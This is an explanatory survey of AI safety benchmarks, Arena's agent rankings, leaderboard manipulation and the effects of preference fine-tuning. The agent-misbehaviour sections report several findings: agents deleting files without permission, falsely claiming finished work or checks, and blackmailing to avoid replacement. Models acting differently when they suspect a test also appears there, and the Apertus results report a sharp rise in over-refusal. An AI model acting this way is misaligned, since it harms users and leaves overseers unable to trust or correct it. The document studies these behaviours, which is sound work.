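Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines five evaluations, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench and one of the company's own, and covers 56 models. It concentrates on harms that nearly everybody condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and ideology, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes its verdicts easier to defend, but it also excludes many of the requests on which chatbots most often have to make a difficult choice.

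The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis explains that it includes compliance because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Such a model could still score well, depending on the type of average. An ordinary average with two-thirds of the weight on refusals would give it 67 out of 100, more than a model that handled 65% of each kind of request correctly. A harmonic mean, as in the F1 score, would score the model that refused everything at zero. Readers need both rates to see how a model reached its score.

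The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without a separate safety filter. These conditions match what a determined person could access. However, a proprietary model's result may partly reflect a filter around the model, so the gap between the two groups can't be attributed to training alone.

Two days later, Arena published a safety ranking for agents. Agents can run programs and edit files, so a harmful request to one can lead to action as well as text. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Arena drew on 180,000 real conversations to pick 735 requests that a model should refuse. They concerned cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena ran fifteen open-weight models on each request five times in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection,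 and other models judged whether the fifteen had helped.

On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2%. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4% of runs. The models helped with fraud more often than with hacking, at 18.9% compared with 11.6%.

Over five runs of each request, models complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests on average, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so with 68.3%. If MiniMax M3.1 Flash had had the same independent 44.2% chance of complying on every run, the figure would have been about 95%. So its compliance depended a lot on the particular request, and otherwise on chance. A benchmark that runs each request once gives a fair average but can't show how many requests a model refuses every time.

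Models complied in 26.9% of runs when they started by using a tool, compared with 2.1% when they started by writing text. This doesn't prove that writing first prevents harm, since a model that is about to refuse will naturally begin with text. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases a model refused in the end but had already acted at least once. A grader that read only the final message would count all of those as clean refusals.

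Arena calls this ranking a preview. It has no human follow-up questions and doesn't yet include proprietary models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. It also covers only harmful requests, so an agent that refused legitimate security work would not be ranked lower for it.

### Misbehaviour that nobody asked for

In all these tests the user asks for something harmful, but an agent can also do damage while working on an ordinary task. Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, measures this with three main kinds of failure. An unauthorised action is something the user didn't ask for or permit, such as deleting files. False attribution is crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source. Deceptive completion is claiming to have finished work that the agent hasn't done.

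The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions with real users. Arena lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. It found that alignment has improved from one generation to the next, but that leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never performed. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports an early ranking with several OpenAI models near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

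The index provides information that neither votes nor refusal tests can. If a user is satisfied because they believe an agent's false claim of success, Arena's main ranking of agents would record the session as a success, since it relies partly on users' approval, praise and corrections. When Arena opened the ranking in June, it had already noticed that agents usually covered every part of a task but less often left a part unfinished and presented the result as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing".

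Real sessions bring a comparison problem, because people give different agents different work. For the main agent ranking, Arena deals with this by choosing each session's model at random. A model's effect is then the average outcome in its own sessions minus the average across an even mix of models:

effect of model k = average outcome with k − average outcome across the mix

Choosing models at random prevents any model from systematically getting easier tasks or kinder users. If models were also chosen at random for the sessions behind the Alignment Index, its comparisons share this advantage.

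Even 90,000 sessions leave a lot of uncertainty about rare failures. Divided evenly, they come to about 3,300 per model. A model that takes an unauthorised action in 1% of its sessions would have about 33 cases, with a margin of error of roughly a third of a percentage point. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from 2%, but not from 1.2%.

Mistakes by the grader can be a bigger problem. Suppose agents misbehave in 1% of the 90,000 sessions, and a model judge catches 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of the innocent sessions. The judge would then raise 810 correct flags and 891 false ones. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which studies the same kind of behaviour in programming sessions, was designed with this in mind. Its judge follows a written procedure for each behaviour, notes whether the case was a "tough call", and marks it as severe only if the misconduct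 was flagrant or had serious consequences. The researchers refined the rubrics with particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases. Marking severe cases separately also helps readers, because otherwise an agent that deletes one extra file while tidying up and an agent that wipes a production database would each count as one unauthorised action.

### When a model suspects a test

These tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but many models can tell the difference. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently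 in it.

The best-known evidence that models behave differently when they judge that they are being tested comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive, and told it to consider, before acting, whether the situation was a test. It chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test.

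If suspicion alone caused that gap, a test could be badly misleading. A model that suspected a test in 80% of runs would show a blackmail rate of about 16%, less than a third of its rate when it believed the situation was real. But the model's belief wasn't assigned at random. In some runs, its reasoning may have made the threat seem more vivid, which could have led it both to believe the situation was real and to resort to blackmail.

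A more direct method is to reduce the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had linked to recognising artificial situations, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This suggests that suspicion accounted for part, but not all, of the model's good behaviour.

The weakness probably matters least for plain harmful requests. A request for help with a fraud looks equally bad in a test and in real life, so a model has a reason to refuse either way, though suspecting a test could still make it more careful. The weakness matters more when misconduct would bring some advantage and the model has to judge whether anyone is watching. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes a related problem with ethics questionnaires, which is that a model can correctly answer that lying is wrong and still lie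 when telling the truth has a downside. It also warns that benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour after release.

Checking whether a model writes that it suspects a test is only a partial check, since it may notice the test without saying so. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, studied newer models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in staged scenarios, and could not rule out such unstated awareness. Awareness would most likely make these models look better than they are, so the failures still count, and it casts far more doubt on results that show no misbehavior.

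Arena gives this problem as a reason for its own role, arguing in the funding announcement reported by IT之家 that fixed tests stop working once a model can detect them. Sessions with real users contain fewer clues that suggest a test, because the users want the work done. They also contain few opportunities for sabotage or blackmail, so 90,000 coding and research sessions without misconduct would be weak evidence of how a model behaves when those opportunities arise.

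## How arena rankings can be gamed

Live votes are harder to prepare for than a fixed test, but a high ranking on Chatbot Arena is valuable enough that developers look for other ways to get one. They can test many versions of a model in private and release the one with the best score, tune a version to voters' tastes, or train on the prompts that voters send. Anyone can also try to cast dishonest votes.

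### Picking the luckiest score

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames and tells them the scores privately. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 1400. After 1,000 votes, each measured score has a standard error of about 10 points, and any one version is as likely to score too low as too high. The chance that none of the 20 scores above 1400 is about one in a million, and the best one scores 1419 on average.

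expected inflation = standard error × c

Here c depends only on the number of versions. It is the average value of the highest of that many random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Versions tested | c | Inflation with a standard error of 10 | Inflation with a standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 | 6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 19 | 9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

A 19-point lead implies a win rate of only 52.7%, a difference no user would notice. But it can matter a lot on the leaderboard, where only about 35 points separated the first model from the fifteenth in November 2026.

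The effect of this kind of luck shrinks if voters keep judging the model after its release. If the score combines 1,000 votes from the private test with 1,000 new ones, the average inflation falls from 19 points to about 9. With 9,000 new votes, it falls to about 2.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much private testing took place. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models Chatbot Arena ranks. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

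The team collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the codenamed models who had made them. They found 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic labs. Adding the leaderboard for image questions brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. Meta's total may have been unusually high because the company was about to release Llama 4.

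In the team's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions, which looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. The team also tried the strategy on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

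Singh and colleagues' other main complaint was that developers received unequal amounts of data. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model, so more battles mean more data. They estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any Reka model.

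Such data could help a developer prepare, because voters often repeat prompts. For example, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the team fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each version's answers to Arena-Hard's prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o as the judge.

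| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled, but its score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly, so the training improved its answers to Arena-style prompts without making it more knowledgeable.

Finally, the team found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models included only 47. The site had retired about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Retirement can distort scores because the prompts change over time. The share of English prompts has fallen, for example, so a model that is good at many languages but retired early would keep a score based mostly on English. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one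 model halfway through changed the final ranking.

### Which objections hold up

LMArena replied that the study contained several factual errors. Their dispute over the share of open models is mostly a matter of definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The lower figure excludes open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Singh and colleagues estimated that open-source and open-weight models together received 38.6% of the data, which is close to LMArena's figure. Proprietary models still received most of the data.

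LMArena was also right that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. Two identical models with intervals that wide would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from such chance differences. By contrast, the 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya Vision 32B slightly exceeds the margin of error on the difference, so voters probably preferred one version.

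The biggest disagreement was over how much a developer gains by testing many versions. LMArena simulated 50 tests and found a gain of only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, close to the result of the simple calculation above. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argued that the critics' simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions, and that its result depended entirely on an arbitrary choice of how much the scores varied.

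Picking the best of 20 versions gains 50 points if their scores have a standard deviation of about 27. If luck gives each score a standard error of 10, the true scores must have a standard deviation of about 25. The winning version would then be about 43 points better than the typical one on average, and luck would add the other seven. LMArena regards the 43 points as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The two simulations therefore measure different things, and the published data can't show which is closer to practice because the scores of rejected versions remain private.

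In its first response, LMArena said its policy stopped developers from simply reporting their highest test score, because it published scores only for released models. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this response disappointing because developers can still see the scores before choosing which version to release. He suggested that the leaderboard state how many versions of a leading model its developer had tested and how each scored.

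On equal treatment, LMArena pointed out that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. In 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including ones for image questions, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. LMArena did not dispute the figure of 27 for Meta. Some developers therefore used private testing far more than others, but the data do not show whether every developer knew that it could.

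LMArena objected to the training experiment because Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and a model judge, so the result doesn't show that Chatbot Arena's voters would have preferred the trained model. That is correct, and we can't use the experiment to estimate how many Arena points the data would add. Still, Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, so the result is a good reason to suspect some advantage. LMArena also said that it gave more battles to the best models, regardless of who made them.

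### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), this put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta disclosed in the fine print of its documentation that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that it had "optimized for conversationality". The version people could download was a different model.

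LMArena added the public version to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version ranked 32nd by 12 April, but cautioned that many models' scores were close together and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below some older models.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena complained that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for the public to examine. Meta had not broken an explicit rule, however. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", and its generative AI head denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets.

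Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", in an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

This case weakens LMArena's argument that large gains come from better models. Voters probably preferred the experimental version, and more votes would have confirmed its high score, but that score was not reliable evidence about the model people could use.

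### Dishonest votes, skewed prompts and extra models

An attacker has to recognise a model's anonymous answers before voting dishonestly for it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that a simple program could recognise them with about 95% accuracy. The team, which worked with Chatbot Arena's developers, then simulated attacks using records of 1.7 million real votes. Moving one of the top five models by a single place usually took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes, while moving the fifth model to first took 3,127.

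An attacker would have to send far more prompts than the number of votes needed, because most battles don't include the chosen model. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took about 206,000 prompts. That much activity gives the site a chance to notice the attack. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost only about $440 without any defences, and they proposed making each prompt or account more expensive through logins, limits on use and tests to block bots. Chatbot Arena already had some of these protections, and in January 2025 its operators knew of no real attempts to manipulate the rankings.

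The team also tested ways to spot dishonest voters from their votes. Comparing each user's votes with normal voting patterns caught attackers who voted at random on other models, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing slightly altered scores would expose more of these attackers but make the leaderboard less accurate.

An attacker can raise a model's rank by voting in battles that don't include it. The Bradley-Terry fit estimates all scores together, so a vote against a close rival can help the model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this attack in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* and found that hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank. The defences they tried did not fully prevent the rigging.

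Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested similar attacks on about 100,000 public votes. Adding fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes moved many models up two or three places. Models just below a cluster of close scores were the easiest to move. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so smaller leaderboards, such as those for search, are easier to manipulate than the text leaderboard.

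They also found two methods that need no dishonest votes. In the first, people send prompts on subjects or in languages that suit one model, then vote for the better answer. Adding Hungarian battles, for instance, moved Reka Core from 33rd to 18th. Filters for suspicious votes won't catch this because every vote is sincere. A better defence is to sort prompts into groups and give each group equal weight, so that adding many prompts of one kind has less effect.

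The second method is to add models to the leaderboard. Because the ranking follows average win rates, a model's rank depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Suppose model B beats model A 55% of the time, A beats model C 70% of the time, and B beats C 62%. B leads with an average of 58.5%, compared with 57.5% for A. If someone adds an identical copy of C, A's average rises to 61.7% and B's to 59.7%, which puts A first although neither model has changed.

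In the experiments, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised another model by up to 15 places, and combining this with selected prompts raised one model by 45 places. With copies alone, giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight but slightly increased the average gain. The experiments used public data, and the researchers did not try to move models on a live leaderboard.

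Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, studied developers who submit copies of their own models. They proposed requiring each developer to rank its own models and using that order to correct the scores. They proved that a developer could then gain little by submitting copies. The correction also makes the overall ranking more accurate if developers know which of their models are better.

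### The April 2026 listing policy

Arena's current listing policy closes the loophole that Meta used. A developer can have a model listed shortly before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical and make the model public within two weeks of the score's release. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model and can relist it only after a new evaluation. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

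Under these rules, Meta could still tune a model to please voters, but it would have to release that model. One possible loophole is that the developer may choose the system prompt for the test. That choice can change a win rate considerably, as it did in Meta's comparison of Llama 2 with ChatGPT.

The new policy also has stronger safeguards against lucky scores. Under the May 2025 rules, a score was provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and it stayed provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes (LMArena, 2025). Now every model that a developer tested anonymously starts with a preliminary score, though the policy requires only "enough" fresh votes and gives no number. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test to avoid a bad score. Retired models now appear on a public list.

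Developers may still test as many versions before release as the system can handle. Singh and colleagues had suggested allowing at most three at a time and permanently publishing every score, but Arena adopted neither proposal. It tells developers their private scores, removes the test versions and shares conversations to help them improve their models. Luck should therefore have less lasting effect than before, but developers can still use private tests to find the version that Arena's voters like best.

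### Paying customers

Arena launched its paid evaluation service in September 2025, and its annualised revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026. Constantin reports that this revenue depends on how much customers use the service. Some of it comes from AI labs that also compete on the public leaderboard. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an investment research note, puts the number of pre-release tests at more than 300 and warns that even the appearance of bias could damage trust in the rankings.

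Arena's answer is "structural neutrality", a phrase quoted in TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. A more specific safeguard is its listing policy, under which Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data so that outsiders can check the leaderboard. This makes it difficult to sell a higher score outright without someone noticing.

This doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Outsiders can check how Arena turns public votes into scores, but they can't see how many private versions a customer tested first. In May 2025 LMArena promised to share all the votes behind its public leaderboard, but in its 2026 policy it promises only "a fraction" of the data. Arena earns more when labs run more evaluations, so it has a financial reason not to limit private testing.

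## What chat evaluations show about preference fine-tuning

Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick pleased voters far more than the public version did. A chat score alone can't show what else differs between two such models. Testing one model before and after each training stage, on both chat tests and tests with answer keys, is more informative. In the open recipes that include such results, the preference stage raises chat scores much more than knowledge scores. Whether it also improves mathematics or reasoning seems to depend largely on which answers the developers paired.

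### LLaMA and Vicuna

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. They evaluated the resulting Vicuna models on MT-Bench, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Model | Fine-tuning text (tokens) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2 | 22 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, about 3,000 conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 32 | 5.95 |
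| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 32 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 47.0 | 26 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-13B, all conversations | 370 million | 52.1 | 35 | 6.39 |

Fine-tuning the 7B model on about 3,000 conversations more than doubled its MT-Bench score but raised its MMLU score by only two points. Using 77 times as much text added almost ten more points on MMLU but only 0.05 on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. The choice of text also mattered. Alpaca-7B, which another team had tuned on 4.4 million tokens of different text, scored higher on MMLU (40.1) than the Vicuna model tuned on 3,000 conversations, but only 4.54 on MT-Bench.

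Calling the change "style" understates part of it, though. LLaMA-13B and the fully trained Vicuna-7B have nearly the same MMLU score, but LLaMA-13B scored less than half as much on MT-Bench. Its repetitive answer about the money supply, for example, had problems beyond style.

Vicuna was trained with supervised fine-tuning only, without comparisons between pairs of its answers. The table therefore shows what the first of InstructGPT's three steps can do, but gives no direct evidence about the other two. Vicuna may have picked up some effects of preference fine-tuning by copying answers from ChatGPT, which had been through it.

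Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues studied this kind of copying in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Crowdworkers rated their imitation models as competitive with ChatGPT, but tests with answer keys showed little progress on tasks that the copied conversations didn't cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident manner much faster than its accuracy. Vicuna's later gains on MMLU suggest that training on enough copied conversations can improve more than a model's manner, although some of those gains may come from getting better at answering in the required format.

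### The preference stage on its own

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) isolated the preference stage by comparing versions of Llama 3 8B that had supervised fine-tuning alone with versions that also had DPO. The DPO stage used about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons made by a model judge. The team tested the models on Arena-Hard and on SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety in which every question has a known answer.

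| Supervised training data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose by 5 to 23 points, while knowledge scores fell by one or two. The drops in knowledge scores are small but larger than the margin of error for a difference, which is about 0.7 points. The changes in instruction following could all be due to chance. Safety scores improved by five points for the Magpie model and by less than one for the other two.

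These results suggest that DPO mostly taught the models to write answers that the judge scores highly. But all three comparisons used the same preference data and a small model, and Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that other data could give a different result.

Two newer open recipes do look different. One is Olmo 3, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe stage by stage. The other is a Swiss family of open models, which Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, released in October 2026. Olmo 3's DPO stage follows supervised fine-tuning directly, while Apertus 1.5 has a round of reinforcement learning in between. The table gives scores immediately before and after DPO:

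| Test | Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 42.2 → 69.7 | 20.6 → 32.7 | 25.9 → 59.4 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 → 81.9 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 72.0 → 77.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 74.4 → 86.6 | 39.7 → 44.6 | 45.8 → 52.8 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 87.7 → 87.3 | 85.8 → 89.6 | 90.8 → 89.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 → 88.9 | 73.3 → 81.9 | 83.8 → 86.8 |
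| Over-refusal | – | 7.6 → 79.0 | 24.7 → 67.6 |

The two teams ran their tests differently, so only the changes within a column are meaningful. In the safety row, Olmo's score is an average of several tests, while Apertus's comes from ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements.

The chat score rose most in every column, but this time knowledge and mathematics scores rose too, by as much as 12 points for Olmo's mathematics. Preference fine-tuning can therefore raise chat scores without lowering knowledge scores, although the 2024 results might suggest otherwise.

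Apertus also developed a serious over-refusal problem. The smaller model's over-refusal rate on the hard part of OR-Bench rose from 7.6% to 79%. Xu and colleagues warn that some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so the absolute rate means little, but the increase is very large. AlpacaEval scores still rose, probably because few AlpacaEval prompts touch on sensitive subjects.

Later training stages can move chat and math scores in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning after DPO, much of it on problems with checkable answers, raised Olmo 3.1 Instruct's MATH score from 86.6 to 93.4 and lowered its AlpacaEval score from 69.7 to 59.8. The final stage for the 8B Apertus model, which trains it to follow the project's published charter of principles, raised its AlpacaEval score by ten points, while MMLU stayed level and MATH fell by three. Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, barely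 changed (33.6 to 33.8). Someone who looked only at AlpacaEval would think that Olmo had got worse and Apertus much better.

### How much of the gain is length

*A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, tested how much a chatbot can gain just by writing longer answers. Reinforcement learning with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning that ordinary reward models had given. The share of the gain due to length varies between projects, though. In the earlier summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, length accounted for only a small part of the preference.

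A bias towards length often starts in the training pairs. In Olmo 3's unfiltered data, about one preferred answer in five was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues therefore limited the gap to 100 tokens in the chat data. The resulting model wrote much shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics tests, where longer working helps. But when the developers tried the models, they almost always preferred the shorter answers. The model trained on the limited data also did better after the final round of reinforcement learning, perhaps because it made better use of the limited space for each answer.

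Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of DPO on the 70B Apertus model. One used a fixed collection of answers from other models, and the other used answers that Apertus wrote during training.

| | Before DPO | Answers from other models | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tests | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Knowledge tests | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics tests | 35.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 |
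| Average answer (tokens) | 253 | 501 | 231 |

After tuning on other models' answers, the chat score and the length of answers both doubled. After tuning on the model's own answers, the chat score rose by less than five points, but answers got slightly shorter and knowledge improved. The two methods also used different judges and grading criteria, so length may not explain the whole 15-point difference. Even so, a developer choosing between them by chat score would have picked the version with less knowledge.

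Longer answers can't explain every gain in score, since the 8B Apertus model gained 12 points on AlpacaEval while its average answer shrank from 359 tokens to 338. Other training stages can also lengthen answers. *Rufus-Air* reports that answers grew longer during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks without becoming correspondingly more useful, which was one reason for adding a stage with a reward model.

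### Less varied answers

A chat test normally collects one answer to each prompt, so it can't show whether a model would give nearly the same answer every time. Robert Kirk and colleagues studied this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) recounts their finding that, for summarisation, reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts.

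*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* traces the loss through each stage of the 7B Olmo 3 models. The researchers, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. They turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, much as BERTScore does for words, and measured how far apart the vectors were:

variety = average over all pairs of answers of (1 − cosine similarity)

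If all 16 answers mean the same thing, the variety is 0. The table shows how much each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

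Both full recipes removed about two-thirds of the variety, and supervised fine-tuning removed more of it than DPO did, so preference fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss. The Think version lost variety steeply during supervised fine-tuning, probably because its examples came from just two models, and DPO had little left to remove. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources, and DPO then removed much of the variety that remained. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models start out more varied than the target text, and that fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the target by raising or lowering its variety.

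Some of the loss of variety is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this effect by measuring variety among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. About 60% remained on mathematics and 83% on IFEval.

The loss of variety is harder to defend in creative writing, where there are no errors to remove. In 16 stories for a prompt, the pretrained model produced the equivalent of about seven distinct ones, while the Think and Instruct versions produced the equivalent of fewer than three. A model judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but a class of students using the same tuned chatbot would hand in rather similar work.

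A count of shared words would have missed this too, because the Think version's stories used more varied wording than the pretrained model's even as their meanings converged. Its answers also became much more alike on prompts from PRISM, which include contested political and moral questions. The measurements can't show whether any viewpoints disappeared.

### Style or usefulness

All these results could mean that tuning teaches a style that judges rate highly, or that it makes a model more useful in ways that multiple-choice tests can't measure. A rise in chat scores with no change in MMLU fits both explanations, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

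To test the effects of style and content separately, Feuer and colleagues edited their best model's answers on Arena-Hard and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer cut the score by 13%, compressing the answers cut it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone cut it by 96%. It is hard to justify a penalty for sarcasm seven times as large as the one for an important error. We shouldn't expect equal penalties, though, because one wrong fact leaves most of a long answer intact and compression may remove something useful. The imbalance may also be smaller with the stronger judges of 2026.

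Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. Judges' overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their style scores and 0.88 with their correctness scores. A strong model tends to do well on every criterion, which raises all these correlations. When Xu and colleagues removed the effects of model strength and prompt difficulty from a different judge's scores, the correlations between helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following were only 0.64 to 0.75.

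Feuer and colleagues also conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. In their comparison of eight leading models, however, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of answer-key tests, and Chatbot Arena scores correlated at 0.68 and 0.65. With so few models, none of these correlations is statistically significant, but they are poor evidence of no relationship.

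Repeated attempts at the same problem support the second reading. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained Olmo 3 model was right 56% of the time and the Think version 93%. But given 16 attempts, every version solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once. Taking the pretrained model's most common answer to each problem raised its accuracy by 24 points. The pretrained model already had much of the ability, and tuning made it reliable. That is a real gain for users, who usually ask once, and calling it "style" would be misleading. However, this comparison covers the whole training recipe, including a great deal of supervised training on worked reasoning, so the gain can't all be attributed to DPO.

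The most useful evidence comes from keeping the method the same and changing the pairs. Ettinger and colleagues applied DPO to an early 7B Olmo 3 model with several sets of preference data. They averaged nine tests, one of which was AlpacaEval. Taking AlpacaEval out of the average gives a clearer picture:

| Preference data | AlpacaEval | Average of the other eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 55.4 |
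| Pairs from the previous Olmo generation | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| New pairs chosen by a GPT judge, mostly from strong models | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| A large model's answer over a small model's | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| Large over small, plus improved GPT-judged pairs | 49.8 | 61.7 |

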